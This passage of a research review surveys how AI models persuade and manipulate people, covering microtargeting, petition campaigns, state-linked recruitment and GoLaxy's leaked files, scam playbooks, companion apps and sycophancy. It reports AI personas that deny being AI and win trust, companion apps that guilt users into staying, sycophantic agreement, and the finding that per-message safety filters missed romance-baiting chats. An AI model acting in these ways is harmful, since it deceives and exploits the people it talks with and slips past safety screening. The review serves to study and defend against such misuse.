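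The cleaner comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the data. The odds of greater agreement after the debate were 48.7% higher with the data, but the plausible range ran from 2.9% lower to 127.6% higher. The original article called this difference statistically significant, but *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) reported a calculation error and withdrew that finding.

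Other researchers found little or no benefit from tailoring messages to individuals. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's details and had it write political messages for them. The tailored messages were no more persuasive than general ones. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached much the same conclusion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. They also found no clear benefit from interaction, whereas the much larger levers study found a substantial one. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts stress that they tested one model with one set of instructions, and that they expect other experiments to find an advantage for tailoring.

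The levers study found that personalization had an effect of 0.4 points, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.6. Its models used people's initial opinions and their reasons for them, and in some conditions also nine other details such as age, party and trust in AI. The researchers supplied this information in the instructions, in the training and to the reward model, and no method added more than a point.

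Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies measured and how large they were. A study with a few hundred people in each group will usually miss a gain of 0.4 points, and when it does report a gain, the figure will be too large. The studies also used different information about people. The clearest gains came from matching personality, while Hackenburg and Margetts used demographics. The levers study added political views but no personality test, so it can't rule out that personality matching works better.

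A model without a profile can still respond to what the person writes, so the 0.4 points measure the value of information collected in advance, rather than the value of adapting to someone. None of these experiments tested what a model could do with months of a person's private messages.

Tailoring an appeal with wrong information about the reader can make it less persuasive than a general one. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people six short appeals for cancer charities and let them divide a ten-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some appeals matched the reader's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some were general, and some targeted a different sort of person. In both of the study's experiments, readers found AI-written appeals less persuasive when they targeted the wrong sort of person than when they were general. Matching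 appeals raised no more than general ones in the first experiment. In the second, they raised 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for general ones, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. The AI-written appeals were the same in both experiments, so better AI writing can't explain why the gain appeared only in the second.

An operator with a limited budget would, on this evidence, do better to spend it on good instructions than on files about targets.

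### Getting people to act

Most of this research measures opinions, but many operators want signatures, money or votes. *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In conversations lasting about seven minutes, AI models tried to get them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition and the voting system, without revealing this aim. To sign, people had to enter their name and email address and agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition.

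In the first experiment, in September 2025, people who had talked with a persuasive AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a petition than people who had discussed a neutral topic with one. In the second, in March 2026, the difference was 19.7 points. The models, the instructions and some of the petitions had changed in between, so the increase doesn't show that newer models are better at persuading people to sign. Effects on other behaviour were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave about 8p more of a bonus to the organisation, and made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a dull task that earned it money. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty was left out of the analysis.

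The second experiment compared eight strategies. All of them worked, and the differences were modest:

- A mixture, in which the model could choose freely among the other seven, raised signing by 23.7 points.
- Helping people plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points.
- Leading people from small verbal commitments to larger ones raised it by 20.6 points.
- Giving facts about the issue raised it by 16.2 points, the least of the eight.

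The remaining strategies, which drew on emotion, identity, expected regret and the difference one person can make, fell between these extremes.

Facts were the weakest way to get signatures, although they were among the best ways to raise support for the petitions. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between how far an approach changed attitudes and how far it changed behaviour. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. These estimates are imprecise because the sets are so small. With eight data points, a true correlation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8 could produce a result of 0.18. The information strategy's good results on attitudes and poor results on signatures are stronger evidence that the two effects can differ.

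This makes sense if changing minds and prompting action involve different people. Suppose an AI moves an opponent of a petition from 2 to 4 on a seven-point scale of support. Her attitude has changed a lot, but she still has no reason to sign. A supporter who starts at 7 can't move any higher, but he may sign because someone has asked him to. Consistent with this, the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who didn't already support the petition, and the effects on signing among people who did.

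An operator who wants to weaken support for a war has to persuade people who disagree, using arguments that hold up against their objections. If the goal is to get people to join a protest or sign a petition, the operator can ignore opponents and look for sympathisers who haven't yet acted. A study that measured only attitudes could miss this second kind of operation. But signing a petition straight after a chat is easy, and the effect may be much smaller for actions that take an evening or carry a risk.

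### How true statements can mislead

If false claims are only a by-product, developers might eventually eliminate them through training without making their models less persuasive. The problem would remain, because a persuader can also choose which truths to reveal. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed how much this can sway even a perfectly rational audience.

In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both know that 30% of such defendants are guilty. Without evidence, the judge would acquit everyone. If an investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30%.

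The prosecutor has to report the outcome honestly, but he decides what to investigate, including which tests to order and which witnesses to call. His best choice is an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and also incriminates three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants:

- 30 are guilty, and the investigation incriminates all 30.
- 70 are innocent, and it incriminates 30 of them (70 × 3/7) and clears the other 40.

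When the judge sees an incriminating result, she can work out the chance of guilt:

P(guilty | incriminating) = 30 ÷ (30 + 30) = 50%

That is just enough for the judge to convict, so she convicts 60 people out of 100, and half of them are innocent. The prosecutor never lied, and the judge knew exactly how he had designed the investigation.

The prosecutor can choose how the judge's belief in guilt varies between cases, but not its average, which stays at 30%. Out of 100 cases, she thinks guilt is 50% likely in 60 and impossible in the other 40. He loses no convictions when results clear a defendant, since she would have acquitted anyway. He therefore lets those results be conclusive and raises her belief in the remaining cases just to the point where she convicts.

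The judge's beliefs are correct, even though her decisions favor the prosecutor. An audience that doesn't know about the selection also ends up with false beliefs. If the judge wrongly thought that only one in ten innocent defendants got an incriminating result, she would put the chance of guilt at 81% (30 ÷ 37) when it was really 50%. Someone who talks with an operator's chatbot is in a similar position, because they can't see the operator's instructions. The chatbot can also leave out facts that hurt the operator's case, which the prosecutor isn't allowed to do.

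Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used this theory to build a test in which one model tries to persuade another. The listening model rated its support for a claim from 1 to 7 before and after. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, raised the rating by 0.23 points with one message and by 1.27 over three rounds. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62. Cheng and You also trained a very small Llama model by rewarding it whenever the listener moved toward its position, and its three-round gain rose from 0.21 to 0.38. It also improved against two other listening models, so what it learned was not specific to one listener.

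The reward depended only on the listener's final opinion, so the experiment can't show that the trained model persuaded by selecting true statements. It also shows little about people. Forty-five people checked transcripts and found the listener's changes of opinion broadly reasonable, but nobody tried to persuade them. The results also depended heavily on the choice of listener. The small Llama model, before any training in persuasion, gained 1.34 points over three rounds against a more easily persuaded listener, which was more than DeepSeek-R1 gained against the original one.

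## How can an operator use AI to win one person's trust?

A seven-minute chat can be enough to get a stranger to sign a petition, but an operator who wants much more from one particular person, such as confidential information from an official or a friendly article from a journalist, usually needs a relationship with them. Building one used to take up a human's time, but language models can now do much of the talking. In the closest experiment to date, which had only 22 participants, people who texted with both an AI and a human for a week trusted the AI more. But in the best-documented state-linked cases, there is no sign that the operators won anyone over.

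### From choosing a target to the final request

The most detailed account of this work comes from fraud, because criminals have turned it into an industry. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 insiders of "romance-baiting" gangs in Southeast Asia between 2022 and 2025. These gangs befriend or court strangers online for weeks, then talk them into fake cryptocurrency investments. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as trafficking victims forced to take part. The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

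A targeted approach has roughly six stages, whether the operator is after money or secrets.

| Stage | What a model can contribute | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the person | Lists of offices, professions and forums from public sources | Decide whose help is worth having |
| Profiling | Summaries of the person's career, posts and interests | Collect the material and judge it |
| First contact | Fluent messages in the target's language | Set up the false identity and choose the channel |
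| Rapport | Translations, suggested replies, or the whole conversation | In most known cases, send the messages and steer the relationship |
| Small request | A request that fits what the target has said so far | Decide what to ask for and when |
| Larger request | Drafts and translations | Take over the conversation, often with senior staff |

Scam gangs and governments choose people differently. Because building rapport takes a lot of work, a gang contacts huge numbers of strangers, drops anyone who seems poor, sceptical or slow to reply, and keeps those who are lonely and responsive. A government usually starts with people who have access to something it wants, and it can't replace a wary official with a lonelier one who lacks that access. Success rates from fraud therefore probably overstate how often a spy would succeed.

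Operators keep profiling a target after the conversation starts. One trafficking victim told Gressel and colleagues that workers had to find out a target's age, job, family background, hobbies, daily schedule and investment experience in the first few chats. The team then decided whether to continue with that target.

The choice of channel seems to matter at least as much as the writing when an operator first contacts someone. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes "Date Bait", a scam that very likely operated from Cambodia and advertised a fake dating service to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisement led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist and asked what the man was looking for. It then sent him to Telegram, where human workers took over with help from ChatGPT and some automated messages. OpenAI thought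 the targeted advertisements were a key reason people engaged.

Building rapport takes the most labour. Gressel and colleagues mapped a scam division of about 300 staff in Myanmar and found that 87% of them worked on first contact and rapport. They describe this as the share of scam labour that AI could readily take over, but the figure comes from a single division. The work is repetitive. Workers follow playbooks, copy scripted dialogue and keep up invented life stories. In one example, the worker poses as a successful woman in the beauty industry, a trade most men wouldn't ask about in detail.

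AI already helps workers build rapport. All 34 insiders the researchers interviewed from late 2024 onwards said that workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish their tone, translate, and draft replies from the chat history. None reported an AI that handled the whole rapport stage alone, mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than a model. Cost may matter less to governments. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) points out that the Chinese firms that manipulate foreign social media are short of skilled staff who know the languages well enough, and a model can fill that gap even if it saves no wages.

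The small request shows whether the target will act, and makes the next request seem normal. In romance-baiting, the victim is asked to make a modest investment and can often withdraw real money from it. The gang then asks for much more, and invents fees or account problems when the victim tries to withdraw. Low-level workers hand the victim to senior specialists before the money stage. Insiders said this stage was too important to automate, since one mistake can waste weeks of work.

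### How intelligence services describe recruitment

Intelligence officers traditionally describe recruitment in similar steps. They spot someone with access, assess what might motivate that person, develop the relationship, and make the pitch. *What spy recruitment theory tells us about the risk of conversational AI* (Kremidas-Courtney, 2026) describes two theories of why people agree to be recruited. The older one lists four motives: money, ideology, compromise (something the officer can hold over the person) and ego.

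According to Kremidas-Courtney, CIA training moved in 2013 to six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The principles are that people tend to return favours, defer to authority, want what is scarce, stick to earlier commitments, agree with people they like, and do what others are doing. The four motives help an officer understand a person. Cialdini's principles are more like instructions for a conversation, which makes them easier to give to a language model.

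Kremidas-Courtney argues that this kind of influence was limited because a case officer can work on only one relationship at a time, and that AI removes this limit. The argument is persuasive for building rapport. But the essay relies largely on experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, whose participants had already agreed to talk. A case officer also has to find someone worth recruiting, get a reply, and judge whether the new source is lying. It isn't clear that AI helps as much with those tasks.

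### "Silver Lining Playbook"

In February 2026, OpenAI described an apparent recruitment attempt, which it named "Silver Lining Playbook" and had seen only at the drafting stage. The company had banned a small set of ChatGPT accounts whose users were probably in China. The users wrote their instructions in Chinese, mostly during mainland business hours. They posed as employees of a Hong Kong company, Nimbus Hub Consulting, but typed the mainland's simplified characters instead of the traditional ones usual in Hong Kong.

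The users asked ChatGPT for English emails to US state officials and to policy analysts in business and finance. The emails offered paid consultations, in which the recipient would interpret policy and advise the firm's clients. OpenAI picked out five features of the approach:

- The emails presented the firm as an authority on geopolitics and linked to its website.
- They flattered recipients by treating their public-sector careers as proof that they were ideal for the role.
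- They offered high pay, bonuses and referral rewards, but stayed vague about the actual work.
- They often described the work as relaxing, promptly paid and confidential.
- They always tried to move the conversation quickly to a video call.

Both recruitment theories fit these drafts. The emails appealed to money and ego, used an invented firm to convey authority, and started with a small commitment, the call. The users also wanted subject lines that created urgency, which is close to Cialdini's principle of scarcity.

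The users also used ChatGPT for earlier stages. They asked which states had the most federal agencies and officials, where American finance professionals gathered online, and what hosts at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster, had covered in past interviews. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and had ChatGPT tailor an email to that person's background. Another wanted help installing software that swaps faces in live video. Scam workers use such software for short calls that seem to confirm they are who they claim to be. The consultancy's emails all led towards a video call, so this user may well have had the same purpose.

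OpenAI found no evidence that anyone replied, and it couldn't tell whether the users had sent the emails. This is only weak evidence of failure, because replies would have gone to an inbox OpenAI can't see. The company acknowledged that the requests were unsophisticated and sometimes looked like ordinary recruitment. It was suspicious because of the false corporate identity, the interest in geopolitics, and the resemblance to approaches by foreign intelligence services that several governments have warned about. The case shows that somebody wanted AI's help with such an approach, but not whether the help made a difference.

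A fake organisation can also get help from people who do not know who they are working for. The Straits Times reported in October 2026 that a Russian group ran a fake Latin American think tank with help from people who did not know it was a Russian operation.

### What the GoLaxy documents show

The GoLaxy leak appears to describe a much more ambitious effort than a few emails. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010, according to Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push*. In April 2025, a colleague sent Brett Goldstein, a former US defence official at Vanderbilt University, a link to a collection of the company's internal files. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reports that the source was apparently an employee unhappy about pay and working conditions. In September,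 the Vanderbilt Institute of National Security (2025) put nearly 400 pages online.

In a Salt Lake Tribune essay (2025), Goldstein and his colleague Brett Benson wrote that GoLaxy was already running operations that quietly insert AI-made propaganda into everyday online discussion. The Record's *The GoLaxy papers* describes personas "handcrafted for a single target" that adapt as they talk. If GoLaxy was using such personas, it would have automated most of the six stages.

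The evidence is strongest for choosing and profiling people. GoLaxy claims to hold profiles of at least 117 members of Congress, more than 2,000 other American political and public figures, and 4,000 right-wing influencers and Trump supporters. According to the New York Times, the 117 include former members, all those listed are Republicans, and the documents don't show how detailed the profiles are or what the company does with them.

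Other files show some of what GoLaxy wanted to know about people. In a specification from March 2024, GoLaxy planned profile pages with a person's education, career, linked accounts, family tree, social connections, favourite words and usual hours online. For Hong Kong, the company aimed to profile 200,000 Twitter users by sex, age, occupation, location and education. In a pitch to leaders of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, its research team said it had monitored 180,000 Hong Kong users and identified more than 3,000 main participants and over 100 opinion leaders in the debate over the territory's national security law.

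There is much less evidence for personas that befriend individuals. In the same pitch, the team claimed to have built several hundred humanlike bot accounts on Twitter, Facebook and Telegram. Their stated purpose was to post, comment and repost in batches, which is very different from befriending someone privately. The company's persona software gave each invented person a nationality, language, time zone, interests, social role and political leaning, then matched their online behaviour to those traits. Such a persona could suit a single target, but it could equally well pass as one of many ordinary users. Goldstein told The Record that generative AI allows personas that are "in theory, tailored to the individual".

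The files also mix plans with achievements. GoLaxy lists analyzing people's psychological weaknesses as a research topic and says the overall system keeps humans involved. In the pitch, the team called its work only the first step of a "Long March" and admitted that the system still fell short of what the state needed. A staffing plan for 2021 lists account cultivation among the areas still to be developed.

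Most of the documents are undated, and most of the dated ones come from 2020, 2022 and 2023. The New York Times found on the company's website that it uses the Chinese model DeepSeek. The Record's account of DeepSeek turning detailed profiles into lifelike personas may therefore combine older plans with a newer product.

The documents describe fake Facebook accounts that spread Elon Musk's praise of China's pandemic policies, and posts that played down opposition to Hong Kong's security law. Both were aimed at the public, and the Musk campaign apparently had little effect. Before Taiwan's 2024 election, GoLaxy recommended messages to exploit divisions on the island, but the files don't show whether its software wrote or distributed any. Former US officials told The New York Times that they knew of no GoLaxy operation in the United States. Ohlberg, who studied the wider Chinese industry, reports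 that researchers found the accounts in GoLaxy's files to be at an early stage, and that fully autonomous systems still seem to be mostly in testing.

GoLaxy denied building a bot network or doing any work related to Hong Kong or elections, and called the newspaper's information about it "misinformation". It said its products rely mainly on open-source data, that it does no special collection on US officials, and that it is not affiliated with any government body. Axios could not independently verify the documents. But former US officials said American intelligence had confirmed that the company worked for Chinese intelligence and security agencies. GoLaxy also began removing references to its government work from its website after the newspaper contacted it.

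The denial is therefore hard to accept in full, but a pitch for funding isn't a reliable guide to what a product can do either. The leak is good evidence that GoLaxy, a company with ties to the Chinese state, collects information on individuals and wants to influence them with AI. But it contains no known example of a GoLaxy persona gaining a particular person's trust.

### A week of texting with an AI and a human

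Gressel and colleagues tested whether an AI could win a person's trust. They recruited volunteers from a university community and affiliated networks for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting each of two partners on WhatsApp for seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o and instructed to deny being an AI. The researchers based both partners' approach on scammers' playbooks but kept the conversations platonic. Thirty-two people started the study and 22 finished.

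At the end, participants filled in questionnaires about how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall, by a margin that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Its advantage was clearest in emotional trust and feelings of connection, and less certain in how reliable it seemed. Participants also sent it 70% to 80% of their messages. One described talking to it as "almost addictive", and another said it was a very good listener. When it forgot someone's name or introduced itself twice, participants accepted a simple excuse.

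To test whether trust led to action, the researchers had each partner ask the participant on the seventh day to install a harmless app as a favour. This stood in for the moment when a scammer asks a victim to install a fake investment platform. When the AI asked, 46% of participants installed the app, compared with 18% when a human asked.

In a group of 22, that means about ten people installed the app the AI suggested and four installed the one the human suggested. The true rates could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 68% for the AI and from 5% to 40% for the humans. Because everyone had both partners, the strength of the comparison also depends on how many people installed both apps. Chance would produce a gap this large about 3% of the time if all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, and about 18% of the time if none of them did. The evidence for the result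 on trust is stronger than the evidence for the result on compliance.

The AI and the humans also recommended different apps, using different pretexts. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans recommended a puzzle app. People at a university might simply find a productivity app more useful.

The human partners were also a fairly weak comparison. They were university staff who had six hours of training and texted participants as part of their regular work, whereas real scammers have months of practice and face threats if they miss their quotas. The AI could also give every participant as much attention as they wanted. It would have that advantage in a real operation too, but this makes it hard to know whether the AI was better at conversation or just more available.

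Even so, the experiment shows that an AI from early 2025 could pass as a human friend for a week and get some people to do something small. A few participants became suspicious along the way, but nearly all of them decided their partner was human. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, but guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers, so the conversations must have contained clues. A warning beforehand might have helped people notice them.

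The 46% does not predict how often spies or companies would succeed. The participants had agreed to talk every day, so the experiment skipped first contact, the stage the Nimbus Hub emails may never have got past. It included no officials with security training and no request that carried a real risk. Installing a free app is easy to undo, unlike handing over a document, although an app containing spyware could be all an intelligence service needs. Companies that offer AI companions also differ from the experiment, because their users seek out the AI and know what it is. A larger study would need partners who make the same request and are equally available, and targets who haven't promised to reply.

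### Why safety filters missed the conversations

The researchers also tested whether AI companies' safeguards would stop this kind of misuse. They gave the persona to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then challenged each model with five questions or demands about its identity, repeating each one 20 times. None of the 300 replies revealed that an AI was writing. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

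Then they tested three filters that developers use to screen messages. Because they couldn't ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, they had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations that covered first contact and rapport. Three experts on romance-baiting checked 40% of the conversations for realism. The filters screened each message separately, and a conversation counted as flagged if any of its messages was flagged.

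| Filter | Romance-baiting conversations flagged | Correctly flagged | Tax scams flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard 3 | 2.0% | 0% | 97.6% |
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 18.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Google's Perspective API | 1.6% | 0% | 0% |

The filters flagged some of the romance-baiting conversations, but always for the wrong reason. One classed a friendly joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment. OpenAI's and Google's filters look mainly for abusive language, so they missed the tax scams as well. Llama Guard caught nearly all the tax scams because they contain threats and urgent demands for money, which are absent from the early weeks of a romance-baiting scam.

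This is a hard problem for any filter that reads one message at a time, because asking about someone's day is harmless in almost every conversation. Gressel and colleagues suggest looking at how a whole conversation develops, for example whether rapid intimacy leads to talk of investments. Even that could fail if a human takes over on another platform before money comes up. In the Nimbus Hub case, much of the evidence OpenAI cited was outside the emails, in the users' working hours, the Chinese characters they typed, and what they told ChatGPT the emails should achieve.

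## Does emotional attachment to an AI make people easier to influence?

The week-long texting experiment couldn't show whether people installed the app because they trusted the AI that recommended it. Separate, larger studies show that a model designed to seek a relationship makes people more attached to it, and that companion apps can keep people talking after they have said goodbye. There seems to be no published test of whether attached users are easier to persuade, and the closest evidence is mixed.

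### How to make a model friendlier by degrees

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) wanted to expose people to different levels of AI friendliness for a month. The simplest way to make a model friendlier is through the system prompt, but users can undo that instruction by asking for a different manner, so the researchers needed a steadier method. They varied what they call relationship-seeking, which includes joking, showing emotion, claiming to have had life experiences, confiding in the user and signalling that the user matters.

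A language model passes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is another list of numbers, which researchers add to the activations to push the replies in a chosen direction. Kirk and colleagues made theirs in three steps:

1. They had language models write thousands of test conversations, each with one reply that sought a relationship with the user and one that avoided it. This produced about 16,000 training examples.
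2. They searched for a single vector that made the relationship-seeking replies more likely when added at a middle layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, and less likely when subtracted. The model's own settings stayed the same.
3. They set the dose by multiplying the vector by a number, λ, before adding it:

new activations = old activations + λ × steering vector

λ sets the strength of the steering vector. The model behaves as usual at λ = 0, acts like an eager friend at λ = 1, and becomes cold and formal at λ = −1. In a check with 297 people, the model seemed steadily more relationship-seeking as λ rose and stayed about equally coherent. When simulated users asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation, models that relied on written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale, while a strongly steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

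This method requires access to a model's internals, so only the model's maker or someone who downloads an open model can use it. But many commercial models are fairly friendly without it. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking was rising. The typical 2025 model behaved like the steered model at a λ of about 0.3.

### A month of daily conversations

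The main trial began with 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender and ethnicity. They talked with the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five doses (from −1 to 1), either personal matters or British politics as a topic, and an AI that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. A separate group of 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again roughly a month later.

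People who talked with relationship-seeking versions (λ above zero) became more attached than those who talked with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below zero). All of these measures are self-ratings from 0 to 100.

| What participants rated | Difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding AI |
|---|---|
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | 14.5 pp |
| Feeling connected to the AI and understood by it | 10.3 pp |
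| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6.0 pp |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | 5.8 pp |
| Wanting to consult the AI between sessions, or acting on what it said | 2.7 pp |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | 2.5 pp |

Attachment, enjoyment and the wish for future companionship all peaked at the half dose of friendliness rather than the full one, perhaps because people were put off by an AI that gushed or claimed a life story. An operator who wants attached users would therefore do best with moderate friendliness, which is close to how ordinary assistants already behave.

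The appeal also faded. In the first conversation, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones, but by the twentieth the gap was 4 points. Sadness at parting grew, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people want something more while liking it less. They placed 23% of participants in a group with "signals of dependency formation". That label overstates the evidence, because the main classification required only that a person's liking fell and sadness rose over the month, however slightly. Relationship-seeking AI still made the pattern more common, by about one extra person in every 23.

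The one behavioural measure gave a weaker result. At the end, participants could leave at once or spend unpaid time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% said goodbye. The rate was highest for a moderately friendly AI, but many people also said goodbye to the coldest version, so relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding versions did not clearly differ overall.

The AI's friendliness had no detectable effect on wellbeing over the month, which the researchers measured with standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties. People felt slightly better straight after talking with a friendly AI, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. Those who discussed personal matters ended the month with marginally worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed politics.

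The paper reports no result on whether friendliness changed political views, though the researchers collected the data. In the political conversations, the AI argued for a policy, and participants rated their support before and after. Each week they also discussed a moral dilemma with the AI and talked about donating part of a £5 bonus. Kirk and colleagues leave all of these results to a separate paper. The results could come close to settling the question because participants were randomly assigned to a friendly or cold AI.

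### What companion apps do when users leave

Some companies sell emotional attachment directly. The AI companion apps Chai and Replika have millions of active users, and earlier research found that about half of Replika's users had a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Such apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so their owners have a reason to keep people talking.

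In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined how companion apps respond when a user tries to leave. They had GPT-4o play the user in 1,200 short conversations on six apps and say goodbye at the end of each, then classified the companion's reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. In other replies, the companion said it would be hurt, hinted at something the user would miss, demanded an answer, or described grabbing the user's arm.

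The sixth app, a wellbeing service called Flourish, produced no manipulative replies, so a companion app evidently doesn't need them. The audit can't show whether the other companies chose these tactics or whether their models learned them from human drama. The apps also have limited opportunity to use these tactics, because only 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of real conversations included a goodbye.

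De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. After a neutral farewell, people stayed for 16 seconds on average. When the companion said it had one more thing to tell them, they stayed for 98 seconds. Four other tactics kept them for between 42 and 63 seconds. People who stayed weren't enjoying themselves more. In the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, every user who got the "one more thing" message showed curiosity, while the other tactics drew more polite replies than objections. In three quarters of these conversations, the user repeated that they were leaving.

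In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" tactic worked equally well after five minutes of chat and after fifteen. This suggests that the tactic works like a cliffhanger and needs no emotional bond. But fifteen minutes is hardly long enough to form a relationship, and appeals to guilt might work better on someone who has talked with the same companion for a year.

Some of the tactics may also drive users away. A further 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The average was 74 out of 100 when the companion grabbed the user's arm and 70 when it begged the user to stay, compared with 46 for a neutral farewell. The most effective tactic, the "one more thing" message, scored 43. This is good evidence that an app can influence its users for commercial gain, although the gain here was about 80 seconds of extra use.

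### Do manipulative tactics work on larger decisions?

Researchers at Google DeepMind tested the company's own Gemini 3 Pro in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a health supplement. One group read cards with one-sided information. Two others talked with the model, which had a hidden goal, such as promoting the riskier investment fund. The researchers instructed the model not to deceive one of these groups and to use manipulative tactics on the other.

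Akbulut and colleagues measured propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, false promises, false urgency, and attacks on people outside the group. Efficacy is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour after the conversation, whether because of a manipulative tactic or an honest argument. To measure behaviour, the researchers asked people to take actions such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus.

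More frequent manipulation often did not come with more influence. In the policy conversations, the only ones in which the researchers counted manipulative tactics, the model used at least one in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate and in 8.8% when not. Both versions changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures than the cards did, but there was no detectable difference between the two versions.

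The other topics gave a less tidy picture:

- On investments, the instruction to manipulate helped the model strengthen beliefs that people already leaned towards. It didn't help it reverse beliefs or get people to invest their bonus.
- On health supplements, the model reversed more beliefs when it had the instruction. Without it, the model was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs.

People were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt when someone was already resisting. Results also differed between countries, so findings from Britain and America may not hold elsewhere. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action on policy and health,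 even though their existing beliefs strengthened less.

The link may be weak because ordinary arguments did most of the persuading in both versions. That would fit the earlier finding that models persuade mainly by supplying many factual claims. But these participants had only just met the AI. Akbulut and colleagues list companionship and romance among the settings that still need testing, and guilt may influence people more there.

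### Warm models agree too much

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) found that a friendly manner can make an AI assistant less persuasive. In the experiment, 407 people in Britain read experts' advice on a fictional city's flood barrier and then talked with an assistant that argued against the experts. Every version of the assistant used the same arguments, but some added greetings, praise and emojis. On its own, this warmth made the assistant about 7 points less effective, on a 100-point scale, at lowering confidence in the experts. The loss disappeared when the assistant also referred to the person's job or hobbies, but the combination was no more effective than a neutral assistant.

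Warmth didn't measurably change trust or final decisions either. In every version, more than half of the people who initially accepted the experts' recommendation rejected it after the chat. Emojis in a single conversation don't closely approximate months of companionship, so the experiment is better evidence about tone than about attachment.

Training a model to be warm can also make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models on replies they had rewritten to sound more caring. On questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals. The gap was 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief. Three models trained to sound cold showed no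 such consistent decline, so warmth is the likely cause. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less affected.

Some of these errors are sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or flattering them at the expense of the truth. Kirk and colleagues' steered model also became more sycophantic, with its score on a sycophancy test rising from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. Both λ values are slightly outside the range used in the trial.

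*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, talking about a personal conflict with a sycophantic AI made people more certain that they were right, less willing to repair the relationship, and more eager to use the AI again. Lee told reporters that delivering the same content in a more neutral tone "made no difference" (Fortune, 2026).

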